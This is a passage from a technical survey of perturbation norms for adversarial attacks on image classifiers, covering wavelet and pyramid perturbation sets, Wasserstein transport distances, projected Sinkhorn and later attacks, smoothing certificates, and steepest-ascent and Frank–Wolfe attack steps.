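A wavelet transform splits a perturbation into separate parts for each scale instead of blurring it. The simplest version, the Haar transform, has three coefficients for every halving window of width s ≥ 2, which compare its left half with its right half, its top half with its bottom half, and one diagonal pair of quarters with the other. Each coefficient is the difference between the sums over the two regions, divided by s. For a 32 × 32 image, one more coefficient is the sum over the whole image divided by 32. This makes 1,024 coefficients in total, and their squares add up to the squared l2-norm of the perturbation.

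A wavelet budget limits the magnitude of every coefficient at scale s to b_s. The corresponding norm is the largest value of |coefficient|/b_s. Setting b_s = s^β gives a family of norms in which β determines whether coarse or fine changes can be larger. The coefficient for the whole image uses s = 32.

| Perturbation | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 32c | c | 0.03c |
| Checkerboard | 2c | c | 0.5c |
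| Block | 16c | c | 0.06c |
| Scattered | 8c | c | 0.5c |

At β = 0, the four perturbations rank in nearly the same order as under the multiresolution norm. At β = 1, all four have the same size, and at β = 2, the coarse ones are smallest. Because the windows are fixed, these sizes change when the block moves, as they did with the halving windows.

### Pyramid perturbation sets

The multiresolution, mix and scale-space norms were designed to estimate curves, measure stirring and compare images, whereas pyramid perturbations were designed for classifiers. Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022) introduced them in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance* to train vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. They reasoned that strong changes to individual pixels can destroy the object, but a strong change in brightness usually preserves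 it. An attack could therefore combine weak, flexible changes to pixels with strong changes that are constant over large tiles.

A pyramid perturbation is a sum over tile widths s,

δ = Σ_s m_s · δ_s, with |δ_s| ≤ ε at every pixel,

where δ_s has a single value on each s × s tile and m_s is a multiplier. Each colour channel has its own values. The standard setting uses widths 32, 16 and 1 with multipliers 20, 10 and 1, and ε = 6/255. A 32 × 32 tile can then shift by 120 of the 255 grey levels, a 16 × 16 tile by another 60, and a single pixel by another 6. Finally, the attack clips the altered image to the valid brightness range.

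#### The norm that the set implies

Herrmann and colleagues specify a set rather than a norm, but apart from the final clipping the set is the ball of a norm. The same perturbation can have many decompositions into levels, and the best one keeps the largest level as small as possible. So define

N(δ) = min over decompositions of max_s ‖δ_s‖∞.

A perturbation δ lies in the pyramid set exactly when N(δ) ≤ ε. N satisfies the triangle inequality because adding the decompositions of two perturbations gives a decomposition of their sum. If the pyramid includes single pixels, every perturbation has a decomposition. Only the zero perturbation has N(δ) = 0, because the levels together can produce a change of at most N(δ) · Σ_s m_s.

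With just two levels, single pixels with multiplier 1 and 8 × 8 tiles with multiplier 4, there is an explicit formula. Within a tile, let M be the largest entry of δ and m the smallest. The tile level adds the same amount to every pixel, so the pixel level has to cover at least (M − m)/2 in each direction. The two levels together can change a pixel by at most five times the norm. These two conditions are also sufficient, so

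N(δ) = max{ half the largest value of M − m in any tile, ‖δ‖∞/5 }.

The four test perturbations follow directly:

- Flat has no variation within a tile, so it measures 0.2c.
- Checkerboard varies between +c and −c in every tile, so it measures c.
- Block is constant within every tile and has a peak of 4c, so it measures 0.8c.
- Scattered varies between 0 and 4c in every tile, so it measures 2c.

Moving the block four pixels sideways raises its size from 0.8c to 2c, because two tiles now contain both changed and unchanged pixels. The norm therefore fails the position test, and an off-grid patch has the same size as scattered pixels. The standard setting has a similar gap between widths 1 and 16. In that setting, the 8 × 8 block has size 2c even when it lies on the 8-pixel grid, because no tile fits inside it.

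#### Opposite treatment of coarse changes

The table compares the norms, with each radius chosen so that the attacker can brighten the whole image by at most 8 grey levels. For each norm, it lists the largest change per pixel allowed in the other three patterns.

| Pattern | Multiresolution | Sobolev, order −1/2 | Scale-space, r = ∞ | Pyramid, tiles of 1 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
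| Checkerboard | no limit | 95 | no limit | 1.6 |
| Block | 32 | 85 | 22 | 8 |
| Scattered | 128 | 117 | 80 | 3.2 |

"No limit" means that only the brightness scale restricts the change. The maximum over windows and the sums over blurs assign large values to coarse changes, so a budget that allows a slight shift of the whole image also allows very strong fine noise. The pyramid norm assigns small values to coarse changes, so a budget that allows the same shift allows hardly any fine noise.

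The reversal has a simple explanation in terms of dual norms. A pyramid attacker who faces a linear classifier can choose each tile's value separately, so the largest change in the score is

ε · Σ_s m_s · Σ_T |Σ_{i∈T} wᵢ|,

where T runs over the tiles of width s. This formula applies window sums to the classifier's weights, whereas the multiresolution norm applies them to the perturbation. With 1 × 1 and 8 × 8 tiles, a classifier whose weights all equal 1 has a dual norm of 5,120, and one with alternating weights has a dual norm of 1,024. The classifier that adds up brightness is now the more exposed of the two, the reverse of the result for the multiresolution norm.

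### What pyramid training achieved

Herrmann and colleagues trained on each image together with an altered copy, adding the two losses. They made the copy with five steps of gradient descent toward a random wrong label, so the perturbation only approximated the worst one in the set. They avoided maximising the loss on the true label because, when they did, the network learned to recognise the attack itself and did better on altered images.

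The main experiments used ViT-B/16, a mid-sized ViT, trained on ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels. They compared pyramid training with ordinary training and with adversarial training on single-pixel changes of up to 4/255. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, except in the last row, which gives an error score for corrupted images (lower is better).

| Test images | Ordinary training | Pixel perturbations | Pyramid perturbations |
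|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.9 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| ImageNet-A (unusual contexts) | 17.5 | 19.2 | 23.0 |
| ObjectNet (varied views and backgrounds) | 29.3 | 30.1 | 32.9 |
| ImageNet-Rendition (art and other renderings) | 38.2 | 45.4 | 47.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 29.1 | 34.4 | 36.8 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 11.0 | 18.3 | 19.1 |
| ImageNet-C (error score) | 52.5 | 47.7 | 45.0 |

Pyramid training was best on every test. Its gain on ImageNet was 1.82 percentage points for networks fine-tuned at 384 × 384 pixels, which is the figure in the abstract, and 1.79 points at 224 pixels. Accuracy fell when Herrmann and colleagues made the pixel attack much stronger, so the pixel attack's weaker results can't be explained by its having a smaller radius than the pyramid's pixel level.

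Changing 16 × 16 tiles alone gave higher ImageNet accuracy than changing pixels alone (81.2% compared with 80.4%), but also a higher error on corrupted images (50.3 compared with 47.7). Changing both gave better results on both measures, with an accuracy of 81.65% and an error of 45.3. Adding a third or fourth scale changed ImageNet accuracy by less than 0.1 points, too little to show that more than two scales help with clean images.

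Without an adversary, pyramid noise helped little: random noise of this kind raised ImageNet accuracy from 79.9% to 80.1%. The gain from adversarial training also depended on dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Herrmann and colleagues applied the same dropout pattern to the original image and its altered copy. When they turned off dropout for the altered copy, accuracy fell to 79.4%, below ordinary training, and the error on corrupted images rose to 54.7. But accuracy on sketches and renditions improved further, to 40.3% and 52.3%.

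Pyramid training also helped models other than ViT-B/16. It raised the accuracy of MLP-Mixer, another patch-based design, from 78.3% to 79.3%, while pixel perturbations lowered it to 77.2%. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, reached 77.5% with pyramid training and 77.4% with pixel perturbations, compared with 76.7% with ordinary training. The 16 × 16 tiles coincide with the patches of ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 has no such patches, so the method doesn't seem to need that alignment, although its advantage over pixel perturbations was much smaller there.

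These results measure accuracy on unusual or corrupted images, not adversarial robustness, which Herrmann and colleagues say is not their concern. The results also do not show that every perturbation in the set preserves the class. The three pyramid levels can add up to a uniform darkening of 186 grey levels, which turns every pixel with a value below 186 black and would leave little of most photographs. A short attack aimed at a random label may seldom produce such extremes, and pyramid training can evidently be useful even if the set contains them.

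#### One perturbation for the whole dataset

In *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*, Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) estimated that five-step pyramid training, which makes a new perturbation for every image, takes about seven times as much computation as ordinary training. They instead learned a single pyramid perturbation for the whole dataset and updated it with gradients that training already computes, which reduces the computation to about twice that of ordinary training.

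A universal attacker is weaker because a single perturbation chosen to maximize the average loss over all images can't cause a higher average loss than the worst perturbation chosen separately for each image. In the reported measurements, the universal perturbation caused far fewer errors than the per-image perturbations, even with a larger radius.

With strong data augmentation, ordinary training of ViT-S/16, a smaller ViT, reached 79.85% accuracy on ImageNet in 12.7 hours. Five-step pyramid training reached 80.10% in 88.9 hours, and the universal version reached 80.28% in 26.6 hours. The gain of 0.4 points is small. With weak augmentation, accuracy rose more, from 72.9% to 74.6%, or to 74.9% when the radius shrank during training.

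The universal version helped less on unusual images. At a radius of 8/255, it classified 35.5% of ImageNet-Rendition images correctly, compared with 33.7% for ordinary training and 38.6% for five-step pyramid training. It was also less accurate than pyramid training with three or more steps on the other four test sets of unusual images.

The pyramid structure was necessary for the gain on clean images. Universal perturbations without it gave 79.64% to 79.81% accuracy, slightly lower than ordinary training at every radius tested. With the pyramid, accuracy was higher than with ordinary training at all six radii from 2/255 to 12/255, although by only 0.04 points at 2/255.

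Chiang and colleagues describe the radius as the l∞ distance between the original and altered images, but this is true only of the pixel level. They used the same multipliers as Herrmann and colleagues, which add up to 31, so a radius of 8/255 allows a pixel to change by up to 248 of the 255 grey levels.

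## Transport distances, which charge for moving brightness

The norms described so far depend on how much the brightness of each pixel or region changes. A transport distance also depends on how far brightness must move to turn one image into the other, so small shifts, rotations and distortions give a small distance, while moving the same amount of brightness across the image gives a large one.

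### Images as piles of mass

Treat each pixel's brightness as a pile of mass. Let x and x′ be two grey images with the same total brightness. A transport plan Π lists the amount Πᵢⱼ ≥ 0 that moves from pixel i to pixel j, for every pair of pixels. The amounts that leave pixel i, including any that stays put, add up to xᵢ, and the amounts that arrive at pixel j add up to x′ⱼ. A ground cost Cᵢⱼ is the price of moving one unit from i to j. The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, is the cost of the cheapest plan:

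W(x, x′) = min over plans Π of Σᵢ Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ.

When the ground cost is the distance between the two pixels, the result is the 1-Wasserstein distance, W₁. The pixel distance can be either the straight-line distance or the grid distance, which counts steps along rows and columns. This choice changes W₁ by a factor of at most √2.

For a 32 × 32 image, a transport plan has about a million entries. *Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) uses a smaller formulation by Ling and Okada, which works for the grid distance. Under that distance, a long move is as long as a chain of single steps, so the formulation needs only one flow for each of the 1,984 pairs of neighbouring pixels. W₁ is then the smallest possible sum of the absolute flows.

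### A norm on perturbations that sum to zero

The flows only have to produce the difference δ = x′ − x, so W₁ depends on the perturbation and not on the image. Doubling δ doubles the flows, the flows for two perturbations add up to a flow for their sum, and only the zero perturbation needs no flow. W₁ is therefore a norm on perturbations whose entries sum to zero.

With other ground costs, the transport cost can depend on the image as well as the perturbation. For example, if the ground cost is the squared distance, moving one unit of brightness by two pixels costs 4. If the pixel in between is bright enough, two separate units can each move one pixel instead, for a total cost of 2.

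W₁ also has a dual form:

W₁(δ) = max Σᵢ φᵢδᵢ, over all φ with |φᵢ − φⱼ| ≤ dᵢⱼ for every i and j,

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the pixels. Think of φᵢ as the price of brightness at pixel i. If two prices never differ by more than the distance between the pixels, buying brightness at one and selling it at the other cannot earn more than the transport costs. The sum is therefore at most the cost of any plan, and the best prices match the cheapest plan exactly.

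Two patterns on a 32 × 32 image without wrapped edges show how the norm behaves.

- Checkerboard of ±c: 512c of brightness must move, and every unit has to move at least one pixel. Pairing each darkened pixel with a brightened neighbour achieves this minimum, so the cost is 512c.
- Left half +c, right half −c: again 512c must move, but now by 16 pixels on average, so the cost is 8,192c. Prices that rise by 1 per column towards the left give the same total, which proves that no plan is cheaper.

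The two patterns have the same lp-norms, but the second has 16 times the transport distance. Vertical stripes s pixels wide have a transport distance of 512sc, so doubling their width doubles the distance.

A Sobolev norm of order −1 without the constant term scales in the same way, because its weights are inversely proportional to frequency. On a pixel grid, with differences between neighbours in place of derivatives, each norm is the minimum size of a flow that produces δ. W₁ measures size by the sum of the absolute flows, and the Sobolev norm by the square root of the sum of their squares. The absolute values make W₁ sensitive to locality. Moving one unit of brightness to a neighbouring pixel gives a W₁ of 1. Randomizing the phases of that perturbation's Fourier components spreads it over the image and typically raises W₁ to at least 18, but leaves the Sobolev norm unchanged on an image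 with wrapped edges.

The flat, block and scattered test perturbations change the total brightness, so W₁ is undefined for them. Subtracting the average from each perturbation fixes this but reduces the flat one to zero. With wrapped image edges and the grid distance, W₁ is then 3,072c for the block and 512c for the scattered pixels.

For a linear classifier with score wᵀx, the dual norm under the grid distance is the largest difference between the weights of two neighbouring pixels. It is 2 both for checkerboard weights of ±1 and for weights of +1 on the left half and −1 on the right. The second classifier is still harder to attack, because pixels cannot go below black or above white. On a uniform grey image of brightness 0.5, a transport budget of 51 changes the first score by up to 102 but the second by only about 55, since the pixels beside the midline soon reach black or white.

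### Projected Sinkhorn iterations

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed using this distance to limit attackers. They divide each image by its total brightness, so a radius of 0.1 lets an attacker move 10% of the brightness by one pixel. For a grey image with an average brightness of 0.5, that permits a checkerboard of about 25 grey levels, but a difference between the left and right halves of only ±1.6 levels. The same radius permits larger changes in a brighter image.

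Their attack repeatedly takes a step that raises the classifier's loss and then returns to a nearby image inside the ball. Finding the nearest such image exactly was too slow, so they added an entropy term that favours plans which spread brightness evenly. The best plan then has the form

Πᵢⱼ = uᵢ · exp(−ψCᵢⱼ) · vⱼ,

and the algorithm, projected Sinkhorn, repeats three updates:

1. Adjust u so that each pixel gives away exactly its original brightness.
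2. Adjust v so that the arriving brightness forms an image close to the one the attack proposed.
3. Adjust ψ, the price of distance, to bring the transport cost to the radius.

To save time, the method lets brightness move only within a 5 × 5 window around its starting pixel. For an image of n pixels, this reduces the computation per iteration from the order of n² to about 25n. A chain of short moves can replace a long one wherever the pixels in between are bright enough, but an isolated object cannot shift by more than two pixels.

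In colour images, brightness can move only within its own colour channel. An attacker can therefore move red and green apart, which produces coloured fringes, but cannot tint the whole image.

On CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues reported these accuracies:

| Network | No attack | Radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.7% | 3% |
| Provably robust to l∞ changes of 2/255 | 66.3% | 61% |
| Adversarial training with the Wasserstein attack | 80.7% | 76% |

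An ordinary MNIST network misclassified half the digits at a radius of 0.5 and 94% at a radius of 1. Adversarial training was again the best defence tested. Later work showed that the attack was much too weak to support these estimates of robustness.

### Why the first attack was weak

Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, tested projected Sinkhorn on two random 400-pixel images that were 0.797 apart. Projecting one onto the ball of radius 0.5 around the other should leave them 0.5 apart, but the algorithm left them between 0.27 and 0.44 apart, depending on the weight of the entropy term. With a radius of 1, the image was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but the algorithm pulled it in to a distance between 0.36 and 0.56. Smaller entropy weights reduced the error until the computation failed numerically. When an attack takes small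 steps, each inaccurate projection can undo the progress of the previous step.

Wu and colleagues instead search over transport plans directly. Each row of the plan has a fixed sum, so once the Lagrange multiplier for the limit on transport distance is known, each row can be solved separately and easily. Bisection finds the multiplier, usually in 15 rounds, and the resulting projection is exact. Each round ran five to seven times faster than a Sinkhorn iteration on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A second method, based on Frank–Wolfe steps, was two to three times faster still and produced attacks that were almost as strong.

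The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks under both attacks, using the best entropy weight that ran without numerical failure.

| Images | Radius | Projected Sinkhorn | Exact projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 95.2% | 63.4% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 58.2% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 89.9% | 30.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 65.6% | 3.4% |
| ImageNet | 0.005 | 38.1% | 7.0% |

The ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, and the network classified 72% of them correctly without an attack. On CIFAR-10, the exact attack at a radius of 0.005 does about as much damage as Wong and colleagues reported at a radius of 0.1.

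*Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Salman and colleagues, 2020) kept the Sinkhorn approach but changed the steps between projections. The original attack used only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. The new attack took larger steps and made the change at each pixel depend on the size of its gradient. Against the adversarially trained MNIST network of Wong and colleagues, at a radius of about 0.13, accuracy was 94% under the original attack, 88% with larger steps, and 39% with both changes. At a comparable setting on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 82%, 55% and 20%.

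Under the exact attack at a radius of 0.1, Wu and colleagues measured 1.1% accuracy for the same MNIST network, compared with 63.4% for a network trained ordinarily, with no defence. The defended network had apparently learned to resist one particular weak attack. The CIFAR-10 defence was more robust, with 41.2% accuracy at a radius of 0.005 under the strongest attack tested.

Training against the stronger attacks improved robustness. Wu and colleagues reached 59.7% on MNIST at a radius of 0.5, where the earlier defended network scored 0.6%, and 56.8% on CIFAR-10 at 0.005. Hu and colleagues also trained more robust networks, but their defended network on CIFAR-10 scored 43% both at one radius and at a radius eight times larger. The larger ball should contain many more adversarial examples, so the attack probably failed to find them.

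### Total brightness and the pixel range

When each image is divided by its own total brightness, an image and a uniformly dimmed copy become identical, so the Wasserstein distance between them is zero. Hu and colleagues divided the brightness of every MNIST test image by 30, and the adversarially trained network misclassified 86% of the dimmed images. The attack of Wong and colleagues preserved total brightness, but their definition did not require it.

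Hu and colleagues add the missing requirement that x and x′ have the same total brightness. This closes the loophole but excludes any uniform brightening, however faint, at every radius, so a guarantee for this ball does not cover changes in lighting. A compromise would be to add a penalty κ for each unit of brightness created or destroyed. This gives a norm on all perturbations, but a perturbation with only positive entries then has size κ times its l1-norm, so the block and scattered perturbations both have size 256κc.

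Attacks usually end by clipping pixel values that are above white or below black. This is harmless for an lp ball around a valid image, but with a transport distance, clipping destroys brightness and can push the image out of the ball. Hu and colleagues found that the original attack rarely had this problem because it often used less than half of its budget. Once they strengthened the attack, clipped images exceeded the budget by 50% on average, and some by more than 200%. They solved this by building the upper limit on each pixel into the projection.

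Wu and colleagues found pixels as bright as 4.1, on a scale where white is 1, in unclipped MNIST attacks at a radius of 0.5. They repaired the finished transport plan so that it respects both the budget and the pixel range. At a radius of 0.1 on MNIST, the repair raised accuracy from 42.6% to 63.4%. They did not repair the projected Sinkhorn images, so the comparison in the table favours that older attack.

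### Whether cheap transport is hard to see

Wong and colleagues observed that their perturbations followed the shapes in the image, which made the attack look more natural than l∞ noise. Wu and colleagues traced this pattern to the entropy term. When every pixel spreads its brightness evenly over its neighbours, the exchanges cancel in uniform areas and leave a net change only at edges. With accurate methods, the perturbations moved the brightness of only a few pixels.

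Sparsity makes sense for this norm because a bound on transport distance also bounds the l1 norm, and l1 attacks tend to make a few large changes. Each unit of transported brightness travels at least one pixel, darkening one place and brightening another, so ‖δ‖₁ ≤ 2W₁(δ). On a uniform grey image of brightness 0.5, a radius of 0.1 lets the attacker choose 102 pairs of neighbouring pixels and turn one pixel of each pair white and the other black, which produces conspicuous speckle over a fifth of the image. At a radius of 0.005, the attacker can do this to five pairs.

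The natural changes that motivate the distance are much larger when measured by it. Moving an isolated digit one pixel sideways gives a distance of exactly 1 after normalization. On MNIST, Hu and colleagues measured average distances of 0.5 for a rotation of 5 degrees and 0.3 for a Gaussian blur three pixels wide. An ordinary network still classified 98.6% of the blurred digits correctly, while the exact attack of Wu and colleagues reduced accuracy to 1.4% at a radius of 0.3. The worst perturbations in the ball therefore have little in common with a blur at the same distance.

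Training against the worst perturbations protected networks against only some of the natural ones. On CIFAR-10, the defended network of Hu and colleagues was more accurate than an ordinary network on slightly blurred images (69.5% compared with 35.1%) and on images rotated by 20 degrees (70.6% compared with 64.1%). It was less accurate on shifted images (84.0% compared with 94.5% for a shift of 5% of the width). On MNIST, it was less accurate than the ordinary network in eight of the nine tests. Hu and colleagues suggest training with larger radii or requiring neighbouring brightness to move in similar directions. The second idea would exclude speckle directly, but their constraint is not convex, which makes it hard to use in an attack.

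*Internal Wasserstein Distance for Adversarial Attack and Defense* (2021) argues that whole-image transport can misjudge similarity when patches of an image trade places. Its distance compares the collections of patches in the two images, taken at several scales, instead of the positions of their brightness. This distance depends on which patches each image contains, so it is not a norm of the perturbation, and it can be small even when rearranging an object's parts changes what the object is.

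### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given radius changes the classifier's prediction. Many certification methods for neural networks start with the range of values each pixel can take and calculate the resulting ranges at each layer. Wong and colleagues pointed out that this fails for transport distances. On a grey image of brightness 0.5, a perturbation within radius 0.001 can turn any one pixel black or white, so every pixel's range runs from 0 to 1, and together those ranges include every possible image.

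Levine and Feizi gave what they believed to be the first certificate for this kind of attack. They use randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. The noise goes into the flows between neighbouring pixels, so each random amount leaves one pixel and enters the next. W₁ is the smallest l1-norm of any flow that produces the perturbation, which allows them to use an existing guarantee for l1 changes. If the winning class has probability p > 1/2 and the noise has standard deviation σ, the answer is the same for every perturbation with straight-line W₁ up to

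ρ = (σ/4) · ln(p/(1 − p)).

In practice, they estimate p from 10,000 noisy copies, and the guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

Noise in the flows does less damage than independent noise in the pixels. Exchanges inside a k × k patch leave its total brightness unchanged, so only flows across its border add noise to the total. The variance of the total is therefore 4kσ², compared with k²σ² for pixel noise. On MNIST, the best median certified radius was 0.0132, with 98.0% accuracy before any attack, while pixel noise gave at most 0.0062. An MNIST digit has about as much brightness as 100 white pixels, so a radius of 0.0132 covers moving the brightness of about 1.3 white pixels by one pixel. On CIFAR-10, the best median was only 0.00022, with 77.6% accuracy.

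The smoothed networks withstood actual attacks at radii about a hundred times larger than the certified ones. Those attacks used the original method, however, so part of the gap is probably due to that method's weakness.

### Later uses of the distance

*A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also uses flows to build a faster attack. It takes gradient steps on the flows, where returning to the permitted set takes little computation. In first experiments, this attack was about 160 times faster than that of Wong and colleagues, but needed perturbations about 1.2 times larger. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) extends Wasserstein attacks and Wasserstein smoothing to time series. The distance is simpler there because the measured quantity can only flow along a line, so W₁ is the sum of the absolute running totals of δ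 and needs no optimisation.

*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) and *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) use the Wasserstein distance to move probability between data points rather than the brightness within an image. Transport then replaces one data point with another, and the ground cost is a distance between whole inputs. If that distance is an lp-norm, the result still ignores how the changes are arranged within an image.

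## Finding, training against and certifying the worst perturbation under a given norm

Robustness under a norm depends on the worst perturbation in the norm ball. A formula gives this perturbation exactly for a linear classifier. Attacks on a deep network can only search for it, and certificates can only bound its effect, with the norm determining how hard each task is.

### The distance to a linear boundary

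Suppose a classifier answers according to the sign of wᵀx + b. The dual norm ‖w‖_* is the largest value of wᵀδ over all perturbations with N(δ) ≤ 1. A perturbation of size ε can therefore change the score by at most ε‖w‖_*, and some perturbation in the ball achieves this. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary has size

|wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖_*.

The l2 blur norm of a perturbation δ is ‖Kδ‖₂, where K is the matrix that blurs a 32 × 32 image with the kernel [1 4 1]/6 along rows and columns. K is symmetric and invertible, so substituting v = Kδ gives wᵀδ = (K⁻¹w)ᵀv. The dual norm is the maximum of this expression over ‖v‖₂ ≤ 1, which is ‖K⁻¹w‖₂.

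If the weights form a checkerboard of ±1, their l2-norm is 32. Blurring shrinks a checkerboard to a ninth of its amplitude, so K⁻¹ enlarges it nine times and the dual norm is 288. The boundary is therefore nine times closer under the blur norm than under l2. The same checkerboard perturbation reaches the boundary in both cases, but its blur norm is a ninth of its l2-norm. If every weight is 1, the two distances are equal. For a classifier that uses a single pixel, or one with random weights of ±1, the boundary is about 3.5 times closer under the blur norm.

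Robustness under a blur norm therefore requires smooth weights. Among linear classifiers that separate the training data, the most robust has the smallest ‖K⁻¹w‖₂, once w and b are scaled so that every training score has magnitude at least 1. Writing w = Ku gives wᵀx = uᵀ(Kx), so this is also the classifier with the widest ordinary l2 margin on blurred images.

Faghri and colleagues show that steepest descent can find such a classifier without any attack. On separable data, with an exponential loss and small enough steps, steepest descent in a given norm converges to the linear classifier most robust under the dual norm. (They ignore the offset b, which an extra constant input can supply.) Ordinary gradient descent is the l2 case. For the blur norm, the corresponding step blurs the gradient twice, replacing ∇ with K²∇. In their experiments on synthetic data, gradient descent gave the most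 robust classifier for l2 attacks, coordinate descent for l∞ and sign descent for l1. The gaps between the methods grew with the ratio of input dimensions to training examples.

A deep network has no single weight vector w, but near a given image, the gradient of the difference between two class scores can replace it. The resulting distance is only an estimate.

### Steepest ascent and projection

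An attacker tries to maximise the classifier's loss over all perturbations δ with N(δ) ≤ ε. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation. The steepest-ascent direction is the u that maximises gᵀu subject to N(u) ≤ 1, and the maximum is the dual norm of g. Under l2, u is g divided by its length, and under l∞, each entry of u is the sign of the corresponding entry of g.

For norms of the form √(δᵀMδ), *Frame the adversary* derives

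u = M⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g).

The l2 blur norm has M = K², so this step divides each frequency in the gradient by the square of the blur's response. The checkerboard component grows 81-fold relative to the flat one. If the gradient is nonzero at only one pixel, the step brightens that pixel, darkens its four edge neighbors by half as much, and brightens its four diagonal neighbors by a quarter as much, with smaller changes further out. The surrounding changes do not increase the loss, but blurring makes them cancel part of the central change. Per unit of change at the central pixel, the blurred size falls from 0.50 for that pixel alone to 0.29.

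After a step, the perturbation may lie outside the ball. Projection replaces it with the nearest point inside, usually measured in l2. For an ellipsoid this is

(I + 2λM)⁻¹δ,

where λ > 0 is the one value that puts the result exactly on the surface. The size falls steadily as λ grows, so bisection finds it. Under the blur norm, projection shrinks smooth changes most. With 2λ = 9, a flat component keeps 10% of its strength and a checkerboard keeps 90%.

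If the blur K is invertible, a simpler method is to search over the blurred perturbation v = Kδ, which only has to stay in an ordinary lp ball, and pass x + K⁻¹v to the classifier. This also works for the l∞ blur norm, whose ball has no projection formula in terms of δ.

The limits on pixel brightness are harder to include. As with transport distances, clipping the finished image can push the perturbation out of the ball. On a black image, clipping removes the dark half of a checkerboard and leaves isolated bright pixels. The perturbation no longer averages to zero, so its l2 blur norm rises from 3.6c to 16.1c. Scaling the clipped perturbation down until it fits in the ball keeps every pixel valid but weakens the attack.

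### Frank–Wolfe steps

The Frank–Wolfe method avoids projection. It finds the point s in the ball that maximises gᵀs, which is ε times the steepest-ascent direction, and moves part of the way there:

δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γs, with 0 ≤ γ ≤ 1.

The new perturbation lies on the line between two points of the ball, so it cannot leave it.

*Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* (Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang, 2021) applies the Frank-Wolfe method to the nuclear norm, where it needs much less computation than projection. Each step moves the perturbation toward ε · u₁v₁ᵀ, where u₁ and v₁ are the gradient's leading singular vectors. A standard iterative method finds this pair without computing the rest, whereas projection would need all the singular values and vectors at every step. Stopping after a few steps also gives a low-rank perturbation.

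For a sum of nuclear norms over groups of pixels, s puts the whole budget into a single group. Kazemi and colleagues choose the group whose gradient has the largest nuclear norm, but the exact maximum requires the group whose gradient has the largest leading singular value. If one group's gradient has four singular values of 1 and another's has a single nonzero singular value of 2, their rule picks the first group, which gives half the gain of the second.

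The table shows what each step involves for the norms in this family, leaving aside the limits on brightness. The cells do not overlap.

| Norm | Best linear step | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| l2 blur, Sobolev | Reweight the gradient's frequencies | Reweight frequencies, searching for λ |
| l∞ blur | Reweight, take signs, reweight again | No formula |
| Fourier-l∞ | Set every wave to full strength, with the gradient's phase | Cap each wave's strength |
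| Largest cell l2-norm | Use the full radius in every cell | Shrink each oversized cell |
| Sum of cell l2-norms | Spend everything in one cell | Subtract one threshold from every cell's norm |
| Nuclear | Leading singular pair | All singular values and vectors |
| Multiresolution | Linear program | Quadratic program |
| Wavelet budgets | Set every coefficient to its limit | Cap each coefficient |
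| Pyramid, levels stored separately | Sign of the gradient's sum on each tile | Cap each level |
| W₁, grid distance | Move brightness between one pair of neighbours | Flow problem |

When windows overlap, there is generally no simple formula for either step. A linear step that is easy to compute can also approximate a deep network poorly. Under W₁, the first step uses the entire budget to move mass between two pixels. The gradient soon stops being accurate or a pixel reaches black or white, so the attack needs many small steps to spread the budget.

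### General-purpose solvers

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics*, find the worst perturbation with a general solver for constrained optimisation. The solver needs only gradients of the loss and of the distance, and both may have corners where no gradient exists. Projected-gradient attacks can handle some distances other than l1, l2 and l∞, as the projections in the table show, although the paper argues that they cannot. A general solver is still useful where the projection is slow to compute.

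The solver, PyGRANSO, estimates the curvature of the problem from successive gradients and sets its step sizes automatically. It was slow on images until Liang and colleagues made two changes. They replaced thousands of pixel limits with a single constraint requiring the l2-norm of all the violations to be zero. They also capped the loss just above the point where the attack succeeds, because the solver otherwise kept raising the loss instead of satisfying the constraint.

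On the familiar l2 and l∞ norms, the solver was competitive with APGD, an established projected-gradient attack. A CIFAR-10 network trained against l2 perturbations kept about 81% accuracy under both attacks at radius 0.5. One trained against l∞ perturbations kept 68.0% accuracy under APGD and 72.8% under the solver at radius 0.03. Its accuracy was 67.1% when an image counted as broken if either attack succeeded, so each attack found perturbations that the other missed.

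The choice of loss greatly affected the results. On a network tested with l1 perturbations, the solver reduced accuracy to 28.6% with the cross-entropy loss and to 0% with a loss based on the gap between class scores. Testing with cross-entropy alone would have overstated the network's robustness.

Liang and colleagues also attacked a network under LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares the internal features of a pretrained network. At radius 0.5, the solver succeeded on every image with the score-gap loss, compared with 97.0% for the best earlier attack. It also succeeded on every image under the l1.5 and l8 norms, but they did not try to choose sensible radii for those norms, so this shows only that the solver runs. They did not test a blur or regional norm. Such a norm would meet the solver's requirements, but success under LPIPS doesn't guarantee that the solver would find the worst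 perturbation under a blur or regional norm.

### The frame-based attack

*Frame the adversary* applies the formulas for ellipsoids to a norm built from a Gabor frame. A frame is a set of patterns that can be combined to reproduce any perturbation, and it usually contains more patterns than there are pixels. In a Gabor frame, each pattern is a wave multiplied by a window that fades with distance from some position. The norm is the square root of a weighted sum of the squared inner products of the perturbation with each pattern. Patterns that overlap strongly with the rest get lower weights.

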